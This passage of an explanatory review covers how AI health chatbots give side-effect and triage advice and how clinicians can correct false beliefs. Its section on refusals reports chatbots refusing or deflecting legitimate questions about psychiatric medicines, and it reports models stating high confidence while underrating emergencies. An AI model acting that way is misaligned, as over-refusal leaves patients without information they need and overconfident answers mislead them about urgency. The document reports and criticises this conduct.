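As a group, the tools also had a higher overall score than four leading general models. The score combines precision (the share of a system's recommendations that experts rated appropriate) and recall (the share of the appropriate actions that the system recommended). Both measures give more weight to serious errors.

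score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A system with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 scores 0.72. Nearly all the systems had lower recall than precision, which fits the finding that omissions were the main problem.

Two of the tools' makers then claimed first place. AMBOSS did so in *Independent benchmark* (2026), and Doximity did so in a post by its head of medical AI, *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study* (Mullie, 2026). Wu and colleagues found no significant difference among the four tools, so neither claim is a good reason to choose one over another.

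The advantage of specialized clinical tools over general models is also uncertain. In an earlier version of NOHARM, the best general model made 11.8 severe errors per 100 cases and the AMBOSS tool made 11.9, according to the trade site PPC Land. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found that general models did better. The published version compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. A referee wrote in the journal's *Peer Review File* that the first draft had "fundamental flaws", and the result remains contested. Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, writes that there is too little independent evidence on whether either kind of system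 improves patients' health.

NOHARM is closer to real medical advice than a test of medical knowledge is, so its result deserves more weight here. But it doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the clinical tools probably also have hidden instructions written for medical questions.

Patients may gain less from retrieval than doctors do. A doctor's referral contains the patient's history, medicines and test results, which make good search terms. A patient who types "my legs hurt, is it my tablets?" gives the system little to search for. Retrieved sources can also mislead. A chatbot that retrieves a statin's product label will accurately repeat a list of side effects that trials mostly don't support.

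Many public chatbots already search the web, but DeVerna and colleagues warn that this does not guarantee they will prioritize reliable evidence. They want companies to treat health questions as a separate, higher-stakes category and answer them only from sources vetted by medical societies. This would exclude a lot of bad material, but the societies might well approve product labels.

### Instructions to be complete

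Since omissions made up most of the severe errors in NOHARM, Wu and colleagues told the systems to give complete answers, in about 200 words in one version of the instruction and about 500 in another. This improved the general models' scores but worsened the clinical tools' scores, probably because it interfered with instructions their makers had already tuned. Developers therefore can't assume an instruction that helps one system will help another.

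Instructions to the model can also affect its advice about urgency. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) told models to reason like a frontline clinician and to consider separately how serious a condition might be and how soon it needed attention. GPT-5.3 Instant then gave an acceptable level of urgency in 90% of 60 written cases, and GPT-5.4 in 88%. Without the instruction, the two models scored between 74% and 87%, depending on the test format. The improvement was measured in a single run, so it could be partly chance.

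People don't always act on all the good advice in a more complete answer. In the NOHARM study, physicians who used GPT-5.4 exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it per case and often left its good suggestions out of their plans. If they had added all its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than GPT-5.4 did alone. Patients have less training to help them pick out what matters in a long answer. Telling a chatbot to "be complete" about side effects could also make it list every symptom on the label, when the patient mainly needs to know the danger signs and whom to call.

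### Models that check other models

Wu and colleagues also tried three ways of combining models: having a model review its own answer, having a second model revise the first one's answer, and having one model merge answers that several others had written independently. The combinations helped only when a strong model did the final review, and a badly chosen combination could do worse than a single model. Review by a different model raised scores by 2.6 percentage points more than self-review did. Combinations of models from different companies did better than one company's models reviewing themselves, probably because the models made different mistakes.

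Models can also flag dangerous answers. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had five small models score answers to medical exam and research questions for seven kinds of harm, such as false information and loss of privacy. The system takes the median score for each kind of harm and flags the answer if any median reaches 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. It flagged 13.4% of answers to questions from US licensing exams and 2.9% of answers to research questions.

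These percentages depend heavily on the judges and on where the researchers set the threshold. One judge's scores for social harm were about twice the panel's average. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa use the judges' middle score because, in earlier work they cite, language models showed almost no agreement on absolute scores. One judge was the same model that wrote the answers. Flagging an answer does not correct it, so a developer still has to decide whether to rewrite it, withhold it or send it to a person.

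Checking also takes time and money, because the jury needs 35 separate model calls for each answer. A company could reserve the jury for questions about stopping a medicine or about symptoms that might be an emergency.

### Asking for missing facts

In HealthAdvice, the test based on patients' searches, the chatbots' most common fault was failing to ask the questions a doctor would ask. A chatbot could give the man with aching thighs a much better answer if it asked when the pain began and whether he felt weak, instead of guessing.

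Newer models ask patients questions more often, but not consistently. In the study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, 37% of free-text answers asked the patient at least one question, ranging from 17% for Claude Opus to 52% for Gemini 3 Flash. More answers (60%) gave conditional advice, such as going to the emergency department if a blood sugar reading was above a certain level. Conditional advice helps even a patient who never replies, but only if the patient can check the condition.

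A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to when it should ask for more information. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) reports that models remained highly confident when clinical information was missing. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), chatbots rated an emergency as less urgent than it was 23 times, and rated their confidence as high every time. Since 95.6% of all confidence ratings were high, they could hardly separate good answers from bad ones. A safer chatbot would ask for specific facts, such as a child's age, whenever the subject requires them.

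How such questions affect errors is still uncertain, because most tests allow only one message. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's replies in advance, so that a chatbot can ask questions before researchers score its advice. They call this the most important missing experiment in the field. It would show whether questions improve the advice, but researchers would need a trial with real users to learn whether people answer the questions or give up.

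### Warnings and disclaimers

Chatbots now rarely say they are not doctors. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, asked models released between 2022 and 2025 a set of 500 common patient questions, three times each. The share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models. Across all years, disclaimers were rarest in answers about medication safety and drug interactions, at 2.5%.

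The starting figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and rates varied widely between companies. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, so the fall doesn't show that chatbots stopped referring people to doctors. A referral is probably more useful than a reminder that the chatbot is an AI. The team tested the models through an API, so it would also have missed any permanent notice on a chatbot's website.

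Evidence that people heed disclaimers is weak. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 short exchanges about problems such as chest pain and a child's fever. After answers with a disclaimer, 50% to 89% said they would seek a second opinion, compared with about 41% to 88% after answers without one. The 89% figure was for an answer advising the user to ignore heartburn because it is never dangerous. But 77% of participants had already judged that advice inaccurate, so the advice itself, rather than the disclaimer, may have made them cautious.

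The wrong answers that people believed are more worrying. When a chatbot blamed a headache with disturbed vision on eye strain or dehydration, 36% of participants thought the advice was accurate. Tentative wording did not reliably warn them either, because they generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when it hedged. The study can't show what effect a disclaimer has, because Denecke and Gabarron did not vary the disclaimers independently of the other features, and participants only imagined what they would do.

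In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) varied where the disclaimer appeared in short texts on medicine, finance and AI. The 52 participants rated its influence on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.40 for a bold disclaimer at the end of the text and 3.12 for no disclaimer. The differences were not significant, and the ratings are a poor measure of the disclaimer's effect because participants reported moderate influence even when there was no disclaimer.

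A disclaimer can also make a system seem more trustworthy. Some of Todkar's participants took it as a sign of honesty. In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, an earlier study of voice assistants, some users found an assistant with a disclaimer more professional, although some did not trust its advice about medicines any more as a result.

Some evidence supports disclaimers. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) cites a classroom study in which a permanent reminder to verify answers made students less likely to rely on wrong ones. This may not apply to patients, because students who expect a grade have a reason to check, while a frightened patient may not know how. If the warning is tied to the danger, such as "call an ambulance if the pain spreads to your arm", the reader at least knows what to do. Disclaimers take little effort to include and are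 worth keeping, but a developer should not count on them to make an unsafe answer safe.

### Refusing to answer

A chatbot that refuses to answer a medical question avoids giving unsafe advice but also withholds useful advice. Such refusals are rare. *HealMed* (2026) reports refusal rates across nine languages of 0.06% for GPT-5.4 and zero for Gemini 3 Flash. The older GPT-4o refused 0.44% of questions overall, but 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu. If the same happens in ordinary use, refusals more often affect people who may have fewer other sources of health information in their language.

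Refusals can also cluster on particular subjects. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a test with 610 mental health conversations, Claude Opus 5 refused ten, mainly questions about psychiatric medicines and requests from clinicians. A patient thinking of stopping an antidepressant needs to know the risks of stopping suddenly, so a refusal could be more dangerous than a cautious answer.

Some refusals are less obvious. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) describes a chatbot that kept pointing to other sources of help, so the user had to persist to get the information needed for a decision. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), people seeking mental health support said that refusals based on a misunderstanding could feel insulting, and they wanted the chatbot to ask what they meant first. Determined users may also get around a refusal, as researchers often did in *Comparing AI Chatbots to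 Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* when chatbots declined to recommend remedies.

Refusing to discuss symptoms is most harmful to people who cannot afford or reach a doctor, because it could leave them with no advice at all. In NOHARM, doing nothing was more dangerous than following even the worst system.

Refusing to answer a question about side effects often does less harm, because the patient will probably keep taking the medicine. A narrow refusal is still better than a general one. For example, a chatbot could decline to design a schedule for stopping an epilepsy drug, but explain that stopping can cause dangerous seizures and tell the user to call the prescriber or a pharmacist.

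### Testing with real users

In the Oxford trial, people using chatbots did much worse than the same models did alone, so developers need to test chatbots with people before release.

Developers can also compare designs in a trial. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* describes a study offered to 5,960 US adults through the Google Health App. The study compared a chatbot given minimal instructions with two versions that guided people through preparing for a medical visit. Clinicians rated the guided conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to the patient. Participants who used the guided versions more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask.

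Clinicians rated safety similarly high for all three versions, so the study doesn't show that guidance reduced unsafe answers. Participants also completed the survey right after the conversation, before they could use their preparation. To test safety, a similar trial could check a few weeks later whether people had seen a doctor or stopped a medicine.

### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and describes it as a "dedicated experience in ChatGPT designed for health and wellness". That description does not show how often the product gives unsafe advice.

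Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 that ChatGPT Health rated 51.6% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. Fraile Navarro and colleagues explain that this figure comes from only four written cases, two describing a severe asthma attack and two describing diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Ramaswamy's team presented each case in 16 variants and counted 33 failures in 64 answers, 28 of them in the asthma cases.

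Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran one version of each case through six general models in several formats.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording and exam-style rules | A letter, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original wording without the rules | Free text | 35% |
| A patient's own words | Free text | 50% |
| A patient's own words | One letter only | 21% |

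When cases were described in patients' own words, every free-text answer counted as a failure recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and typically the same day. Many also advised going to the emergency department if a test result was high or symptoms returned. The physician who checked a sample of the answers doubted that the asthma cases needed the highest level of urgency. Headlines that the product misses half of emergencies therefore go well beyond the evidence.

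The retest does not show that ChatGPT Health is safe either, because the team could not get access to it. In the original data, ChatGPT Health rated the urgency of ketoacidosis too low in five of 32 answers. It gave acceptable advice in 80.0% of the 60 original cases, compared with an average of 81.8% for the six general models, so it had no clear advantage over them on this test.

### Rules for consumer chatbots

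A hospital that uses AI is already subject to professional licensing, malpractice liability, medical device rules and institutional review. DeVerna and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that this system does not cover consumer chatbots, and that the privacy protections for medical records do not apply to mainstream chatbots. In the US, a law known as Section 230 protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, but it is unsettled whether the law also protects a company from liability for its chatbot's answers.

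The EU's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated content in a form that computers can read. It also requires labels on deepfakes and on published AI-written text about matters of public interest. These rules help people recognise where content came from, but they don't make a chatbot's private answer about a medicine more accurate.

A German case could have more influence on accuracy. DeVerna and colleagues report that in May 2026 a Munich court barred Google from repeating untrue statements about certain publishers in its AI search summaries. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements and rejected the argument that Google was not responsible because it told users to verify them. The ruling is preliminary and concerned damage to reputation, not health. If other courts apply the same reasoning to medical answers, disclaimers will give companies less legal protection,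 and companies will have a stronger reason to prevent errors.

### Comparing the measures

| Measure | Evidence on errors | Evidence on behaviour | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from medical sources | Clinical tools had the fewest severe errors in NOHARM, but general models did better in another comparison | Neither comparison measured what patients did | Can repeat misleading product labels |
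| Instructions to be complete | Helped general models and worsened clinical tools | Physicians left out many good suggestions | Longer answers |
| Models checking one another | Helped when a strong model did the final review | Not measured | Slower and more expensive answers |
| Asking for missing facts | Probably helps, but most tests allow only one message | Users say they want questions | More effort before the user gets advice |
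| Disclaimers | Leave the error in place | Mixed, and mostly about what people say they would do | Can make a chatbot seem more trustworthy |
| Refusal | Prevents unsafe and useful answers alike | Some users feel insulted or find a way around it | Leaves some people with no advice |
| Testing with real users | Reveals failures that tests of the model alone miss | Guided users felt better prepared, but the study did not track what they did next | Time and money before release |

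## Wording side-effect information and correcting false beliefs

An accurate answer about a drug's side effects can still cause symptoms. In a trial that Colloca describes, doctors gave men finasteride, a prostate drug, and gave only half of them the accurate warning that it can occasionally affect libido, erections and ejaculation. Of the men who were warned, 43% reported side effects, compared with 15.3% of the others. As in the silodosin trial, some of the extra reports may have been of real drug effects. Still, the wording of an answer needs as much care as its facts. Some patients will also already believe something false by the time anyone can help them.

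### Saying how many people are not affected

"Ten in 100 people get a headache" and "90 in 100 people do not get a headache" describe the same risk. The second wording is called positive framing. Webster, Weinman and Rubin (2018), in *Positively framed risk information in patient information leaflets reduces side effect reporting*, tested it on 203 healthy volunteers who took a placebo they believed was a well-known medicine. An hour later, 54.5% of those given a standard leaflet blamed the tablet for at least one symptom, compared with 39.2% of those given a positively framed one. That is about one person fewer for every seven who read the positively framed leaflet. The number and severity of the symptoms people blamed on the tablet did not differ significantly between the two groups.

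The standard leaflet also called a risk of 1 in 10 "common", while the new one called it "uncommon". *Provision of information about drug side-effects to patients* reports four studies in which more than 750 people grossly overestimated risks described with the verbal labels that European guidance recommended, such as "very rare" and "very common". Some of the benefit of positive framing may therefore come from dropping the word "common".

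A larger trial had the same problem. In *The effect of positively framing side-effect risk in two different formats*, Webster and Rubin (2020) showed 1,067 adults in England a leaflet for an invented antibiotic. About 35% of those who read the current style of leaflet thought they were likely to get diarrhoea, compared with 8% of those who read a positively framed leaflet using frequencies ("8 in 10 people are not affected") and 6% of those who read one using percentages. Readers found all three leaflets equally credible. Those given positively framed frequencies estimated risk more accurately than those given percentages, and as accurately as those given the current leaflet.

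These results come from careful readers, because the survey excluded the 63% of people assigned a leaflet who spent less than a minute on it or failed a question about it. Someone skimming a chatbot's answer on a phone may be more like the people it excluded.

Lower expectations do not always lead to fewer symptoms. In *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects*, Kube, Kelley and colleagues (2026) first confirmed with 244 people that positive framing makes side effects seem less likely. Unlike Webster and Rubin, they found that frequencies worried people more than percentages. They then gave 179 volunteers an inert "painkilling" cream and described the risk of itching in different ways. Only 11% reported an itch, and the wording made no significant difference. In a third study, people who had been warned about itching reported it no more often than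 people who had not. Since the warning did not increase reports of itching, the experiments could hardly show whether better wording would prevent it.

How a risk is described can also affect whether people accept a treatment. *Effects of side-effect risk framing strategies on COVID-19 vaccine intentions* reports a trial with 8,998 adults in the US and the UK. Adding the words "very low risk" beside the numerical risk and comparing it with the risk of dying in a motor accident raised willingness to be vaccinated by 6.1 percentage points. Misinformation lowered willingness by about as much in the 2020 vaccine experiment, though both studies measured only intentions.

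### Simpler leaflets

A leaflet can also leave out symptoms that patients would have had without the drug. For *Nocebo effects of a simplified package leaflet compared to unstandardised oral information* (2019), Prediger, Meyer and colleagues wrote a new ibuprofen leaflet that subtracted the rate of symptoms on placebo from the rate on the drug. The standard leaflet listed stomach and bowel trouble as occurring "very often", meaning in more than 1 patient in 10. The new one said that ibuprofen caused such trouble in about 1 person in 100 and that about 99 in 100 had none from the drug. It still named the serious risks, such as stomach bleeding, and said there were no good figures for how often they occur.

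The team tested the new leaflet in a trial of 102 patients who were going home with ibuprofen after orthopaedic surgery. Adverse events occurred in 6 of the 35 patients given the new leaflet, 8 of the 34 given the standard one and 4 of the 33 given no leaflet. A nocebo effect would produce this pattern, with the lowest rate in patients given no leaflet and the highest in those given the standard one, but chance could easily explain it. The risk with the new leaflet could have been anything from about a quarter of the risk with the standard leaflet to nearly double it. Such a leaflet is worth using because it is more accurate, whether or not it prevents symptoms.

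Plain language alone may do little to improve comprehension or reduce anxiety. Xanthos (2026), in *Diagnostic Communication and the Care That Follows*, describes an online experiment in which 803 people read either an original brain scan report or an AI-simplified version. Average comprehension was 5.61 out of 7 for the original and 5.78 for the simplified version, and anxiety did not differ significantly.

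### Telling people about the nocebo effect

Another approach is to explain that expecting a side effect can produce one. In *Minimizing Drug Adverse Events by Informing About the Nocebo Effect*, Pan, Kinitz and colleagues (2019) recruited 44 people with weekly headaches who thought they were joining a trial of a headache drug. Everyone took a placebo after reading a leaflet that listed seven possible side effects. For 24 of them, the leaflet also explained the nocebo effect.

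Two minutes later, 70.5% of all participants blamed the pill for at least one symptom. Participants who had read the explanation scored 3.3 points lower on a 60-point symptom scale, a moderate effect (*d* = 0.59, measured in standard deviations like *g*). After four days the groups did not differ. The study could reliably detect only a large effect, so it could have missed a smaller lasting one. It also asked only about symptoms that people attributed to the pill, so the explanation may have changed what they blamed for their symptoms without changing how they felt.

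The explanation overstated the nocebo effect by attributing more than half of the side effects people experience to their expectations. That figure probably counts everyday symptoms as nocebo effects, so a chatbot that repeated it would misinform people while trying to correct false beliefs.

The best evidence in patients taking a real drug comes from *Preventing adverse events of chemotherapy for gastrointestinal cancer by educating patients*, a trial in which 100 people starting chemotherapy received either nocebo education or the same amount of attention without it. At 12 weeks, the educated group's total rating for seven adverse events was 4.04 points lower on a 70-point scale, or about half a point per symptom on a scale from 0 to 10. According to Xanthos, the groups did not differ at ten days, 30% of patients dropped out, and clinicians' ratings of side effects showed a different pattern.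 Xanthos also cites a 2025 review of 21 controlled studies of nocebo education, which concluded that the clinical evidence was limited.

Teaching patients about the nocebo effect also changes what they want to know. In *Informing About the Nocebo Effect Affects Patients' Need for Information About Antidepressants* (2021), Nestoriuc, Pan and colleagues gave 97 patients who had recently started an antidepressant a page to read about either the nocebo effect or the history of antidepressants. Those who read about the nocebo effect were less keen to hear about every side effect and more interested in how antidepressants and expectations work. The study did not measure symptoms. Only three of the 49 patients in the nocebo group could describe the effect beforehand, so most people who ask a chatbot about side effects have probably never heard of it.

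*Identifying the psychological effects of nocebo education* (Görner, Spotts and Geers, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments, in which 220 and 252 US adults imagined having treatment for back pain. Those who watched a six-minute video about the nocebo effect had slightly lower expectations of side effects in general (3.92 against 4.29 on a 7-point scale in the first experiment). Their expectations of particular side effects, such as nausea, did not change significantly. The largest change was in how likely they were to avoid side-effect information, which rose from 34 to 54 on a 100-point scale. Avoiding this information may reduce nocebo symptoms, but someone taking a statin may then never learn which muscle symptoms need a blood test.

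### The conflict with informed consent

Patients need to know a treatment's risks to decide whether to accept it, but hearing about those risks can make some of them ill. Doctors can't resolve this by leaving out risks. Webster and Rubin cite a UK Supreme Court ruling that doctors should not "cherry pick" the risks they tell patients about.

Positive framing avoids the problem of withholding information in principle, but it can still mislead. The new leaflets for the invented antibiotic described diarrhoea as "uncommon" when it affected 2 people in 10. Stating both the number affected and the number not affected, as the ibuprofen leaflet did, is more honest, although it may do less to lower expectations of side effects.

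*To tell the truth, the whole truth, may do patients harm* proposes "contextualized informed consent", in which the doctor adapts the information to the side effects, the patient and the diagnosis. In some versions, the doctor leaves out vague symptoms such as tiredness. But patients give these symptoms among their reasons for stopping medicines, so they may matter to the decision about treatment. *Avoidance of nocebo effects by coincident naming of treatment benefits* notes another criticism, that patients may find the withheld information elsewhere. Chatbots make this objection much stronger, because a patient can get the full list within seconds of leaving the doctor's office. Fortunato, Wasserman and Menkes nevertheless argue in *When Respecting Autonomy Is Harmful* for guidelines that would let doctors withhold some information.

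A better approach is to let patients choose how much to hear. In authorized concealment, the doctor explains the nocebo effect and asks whether the patient wants to know about mild side effects. Colloca would limit this to mild and temporary effects and have doctors disclose serious or lasting ones whatever the patient prefers. *The Nocebo Effect and Informed Consent*, a set of lecture slides, suggests starting appointments with a scale from 0 ("I want to know everything") to 10 (nothing "unless the harm is great"). Blease (2015), in *Authorized Concealment and Authorized Deception*, objects that well-intended secrets are themselves likely to induce nocebo effects. Patients who know that the doctor is withholding side effects may imagine worse ones.

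The conflict between informing patients fully and avoiding nocebo effects may be smaller than it looks. *Nocebo effects by providing informed consent in shared decision making* reports a pilot trial in which the amount of information patients received had no detectable nocebo effect. The paper encourages doctors to inform patients thoroughly, but acknowledges that a larger trial might find a difference.

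A chatbot can offer this choice more easily than a leaflet. It could always give the danger signs and the side effects that trials have confirmed, then ask whether the user wants the rest. Users who say yes should get the complete list, with the unproven entries marked.

### One answer, rewritten

The man with aching thighs, from the invented case, might receive this answer:

An AI answer could mislead a patient who takes statins by saying that muscle pain is a very common side effect, that the tablets are almost certainly the cause, and that the patient should stop taking them. In blinded trials, most muscle pain reported by people taking statins was not caused by the drug, and stopping statins can raise the risk of heart attack and stroke. The answer could mislead further by listing memory loss, depression, sleep problems and liver damage as side effects, without explaining that trials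 have not shown that statins cause the first three and that serious liver damage is rare.

A better version would be:

> Statins can cause muscle pain, but an ache like yours usually has another cause. You should see a doctor today if the pain is severe, your muscles feel weak or your urine is dark, because these can be signs of rare muscle damage, which a blood test can check for. Otherwise, it's best to keep taking the tablets until you have spoken to your doctor or pharmacist. In the first year on a statin, about 1 person in 100 gets muscle symptoms because of the drug, and about 99 in 100 do not. In trials, people taking dummy tablets had aches almost as often as people taking statins. Among people at raised risk who have not had a heart attack or stroke, taking an effective dose for five years prevents one of these or a similar event in about 5 in 100. The benefit is larger for people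 who already have heart disease. When did the ache start, what dose do you take, and do you take any other medicines? I can also go through the other side effects if you would like.

| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| "Almost certainly the cause" became "usually has another cause" | In the first year on a moderate dose, a statin causes about 1 in 15 of the muscle symptoms people report. |
| Danger signs come near the top | Myopathy is rare but serious, and readers often miss good advice in a long answer. |
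| "Stop taking them" became "keep taking the tablets until you have spoken to your doctor or pharmacist" | Stopping gives up the protection, probably for no benefit. |
| "Very common" became a number | People overestimate risks described in words. |
| The number appears both ways | The positive half may lower expectations, and the other half keeps the risk in plain view. |
| The answer mentions dummy tablets | This shows that many people would ache without the drug. |
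| Memory loss, depression and sleep problems are gone | Large trials found no reliable excess of any of them. |
| "Liver damage" is gone | Statins cause some abnormal liver tests, but trials found no reliable excess of liver failure. The man can ask for the details. |
| The benefit is included | He can't judge a risk without knowing what he gains. |
| The answer ends with questions | His dose and other medicines could change the advice. |

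The new answer doesn't mention the nocebo effect because the man already has pain, and a chatbot that hasn't examined him could easily seem to be saying he is imagining it. That explanation is better suited to a patient who asks before taking the first tablet. The new answer is also about five times as long as the old one, and only a trial could show whether people read to the end.

### Whether corrections last

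Warning people about the nocebo effect in advance can help protect them from a wrong and alarming health answer. In an experiment that Görner and colleagues cite, people who first learned about the effect reported fewer symptoms from sham wind-farm "infrasound" than people who didn't. But the warning has to come before the alarming answer, and worried patients have usually read that answer by the time they talk to a doctor or relative.

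Some useful evidence on correcting false beliefs comes from penicillin allergy, which many people wrongly believe they have and which a supervised dose can rule out. Xanthos describes a follow-up of people six months after such testing, in which 23 of 351 (7%) still considered themselves allergic and 34 (10%) avoided penicillin. Some of them had good reason, because they had had new reactions. Most people therefore seem to accept a correction when it is based on a test of their own body. However, in another group, 15 of 88 patients had the allergy wrongly put back on their records within a year.

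Behaviour can change too. In a randomised trial of 823 adults with a recorded penicillin allergy, 18% of those offered testing, support and an updated record were later prescribed a first-choice penicillin, compared with 3% of those given usual care. The trial tested the whole package, so it can't show how much the explanation contributed.

AI can also change beliefs by arguing with people. In a 2024 experiment in Science, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot instructed to refute it. Belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. The experiment did not involve medical decisions. In the HPV trial by Sehgal and colleagues, the chatbots had no effect on parents' intentions after 45 days and did not increase reported vaccinations. Together, the two trials suggest that a conversation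 with AI can weaken a false belief for months but is not enough to change what people do.

A belief about a side effect may be harder to change than either of these, because the patient has a recurring symptom that seems to confirm it. New experience may change the belief more effectively than argument. Xanthos describes a laboratory study in which volunteers lost a learned nocebo response more readily when researchers replaced the bad experience with a good one than when they just stopped repeating the bad one. For a patient, the equivalent would be a few comfortable weeks on the tablet.

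### How to talk to the patient

A clinician can start by asking what the person read and what they think it means. If the chatbot conversation is still on the person's phone, the two can read it together. The daughter who passed on the warning about her father's statin may have left out a caveat, and the chatbot may have answered a different question from the one he remembers asking. Asking also shows whether the answer was false or only alarming, because the two need different replies.

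The next step is to listen to the patient describe the symptom before explaining it. In a trial that Xanthos describes, 202 people with recent back pain received either intensive education or active listening, on top of ordinary care. Three months later, the two groups' average pain differed by only 0.3 points out of 10, which could be due to chance. Back pain is not a side effect, but the result is a reason not to assume that a long explanation will help more than listening.

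The next step is for a doctor or pharmacist to check whether the drug could be to blame, considering the dose, the patient's other medicines and illnesses, and whether a blood test is needed. Timing is weaker evidence than most people expect. Howard and colleagues could not distinguish the statin from the placebo by how sharply symptoms rose when SAMSON's participants started a month's tablets, or by how much they eased afterwards. A normal test result may not reassure patients much. Xanthos cites a review of 14 trials in which diagnostic tests did not clearly reduce worry overall among patients at low risk of serious disease. It helps to explain before the test what a normal result would and would not rule out.

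The numbers should come only after the patient has been told that his pain deserves investigation, because he is then more likely to listen to them. They should be given as people rather than percentages: in the first year, the drug affects 1 person in 100 and does not affect the other 99.

Finally, you and the patient can agree on a test that could prove either of you wrong. For a statin, the prescriber might suggest a few weeks off the tablets and a few weeks on, perhaps at a lower dose or with a different statin. It helps to decide in advance how long each period will last, how the patient will score the symptom, and what result would justify stopping, and to repeat the comparison if possible. One SAMSON participant had extreme symptoms in the second and third statin months but none like them in the first, so a test with only one statin month could have led to the wrong conclusion.

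Such a test is still open to nocebo effects, because the patient knows when he is taking the drug. A blinded n-of-1 trial avoids this, but SAMSON needed specially made placebo tablets, which an ordinary clinic can seldom arrange. Nobody should try any version of this with a medicine that is dangerous to interrupt, such as an epilepsy drug or an anticoagulant, unless the prescriber has planned it.

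Relatives can ask, listen and help keep the record, but they should avoid asking about the pain at every meal. *The "Are You OK?" Paradox*, a 2026 review, describes how frequent checking for side effects can keep attention on the symptoms. One pain score at a fixed time each day is enough.

### What happened after SAMSON

Patients who see a test of their own symptoms may restart statins, as many did after SAMSON. None of the 60 participants had intended to go back to statins. After the trial, a doctor and a nurse went through each person's results with them. Six months later, 30 were taking statins again, including ten who had stopped tablets early during the trial because of intolerable symptoms. Another four planned to restart, and the team could not reach one participant.

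Eighteen of the remaining 25 said they stayed off statins because of side effects. Four said their cholesterol had improved without the drugs, and three gave other reasons, including one who felt too old. Showing people their results did not persuade everyone, and it should not have, since a few may have had a true reaction to the drug.

Everyone received their results, so there was no comparison group to show how many would have restarted without them. The participants were willing to spend a year testing a drug that had made them feel ill, which suggests that they were more open to it than most people who give up. Taking tablets for a year, with permission to stop whenever symptoms became intolerable, may also have made statins less frightening. It is encouraging that half restarted after stopping because of symptoms, but to show that seeing their results was the cause, the team would have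 needed to withhold the results from a randomly chosen group for six months.

### When the reaction is real

The worst mistake in correcting a false belief is to tell a patient with a real reaction that it is all in the mind. Trials such as SAMSON show what is likely on average but, as Xanthos points out, they can't show that a particular patient's symptom is a nocebo effect. A doctor who tells every first-year patient with muscle symptoms that the statin isn't the cause will be wrong about one in 15 of them, and some of those may have myopathy.

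Dismissing a patient's symptoms can do harm even when the doctor is right about the cause. A nocebo symptom hurts as much as any other, and a patient who feels accused of inventing it may stop the medicine, stop reporting symptoms, or go back to the chatbot, where the pain was taken seriously. Xanthos advises discussing expectations without implying that patients caused their symptoms or should stop reporting them.

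The wording can be simple: "The pain is real, and we don't yet know what is causing it. The tablet is one possibility, though not the most likely one." This is accurate whatever the test later shows, whereas "It's just the nocebo effect" is a diagnosis that nobody has made. If the pain gets worse or new weakness appears, the patient needs another examination, however convincing the first explanation was.
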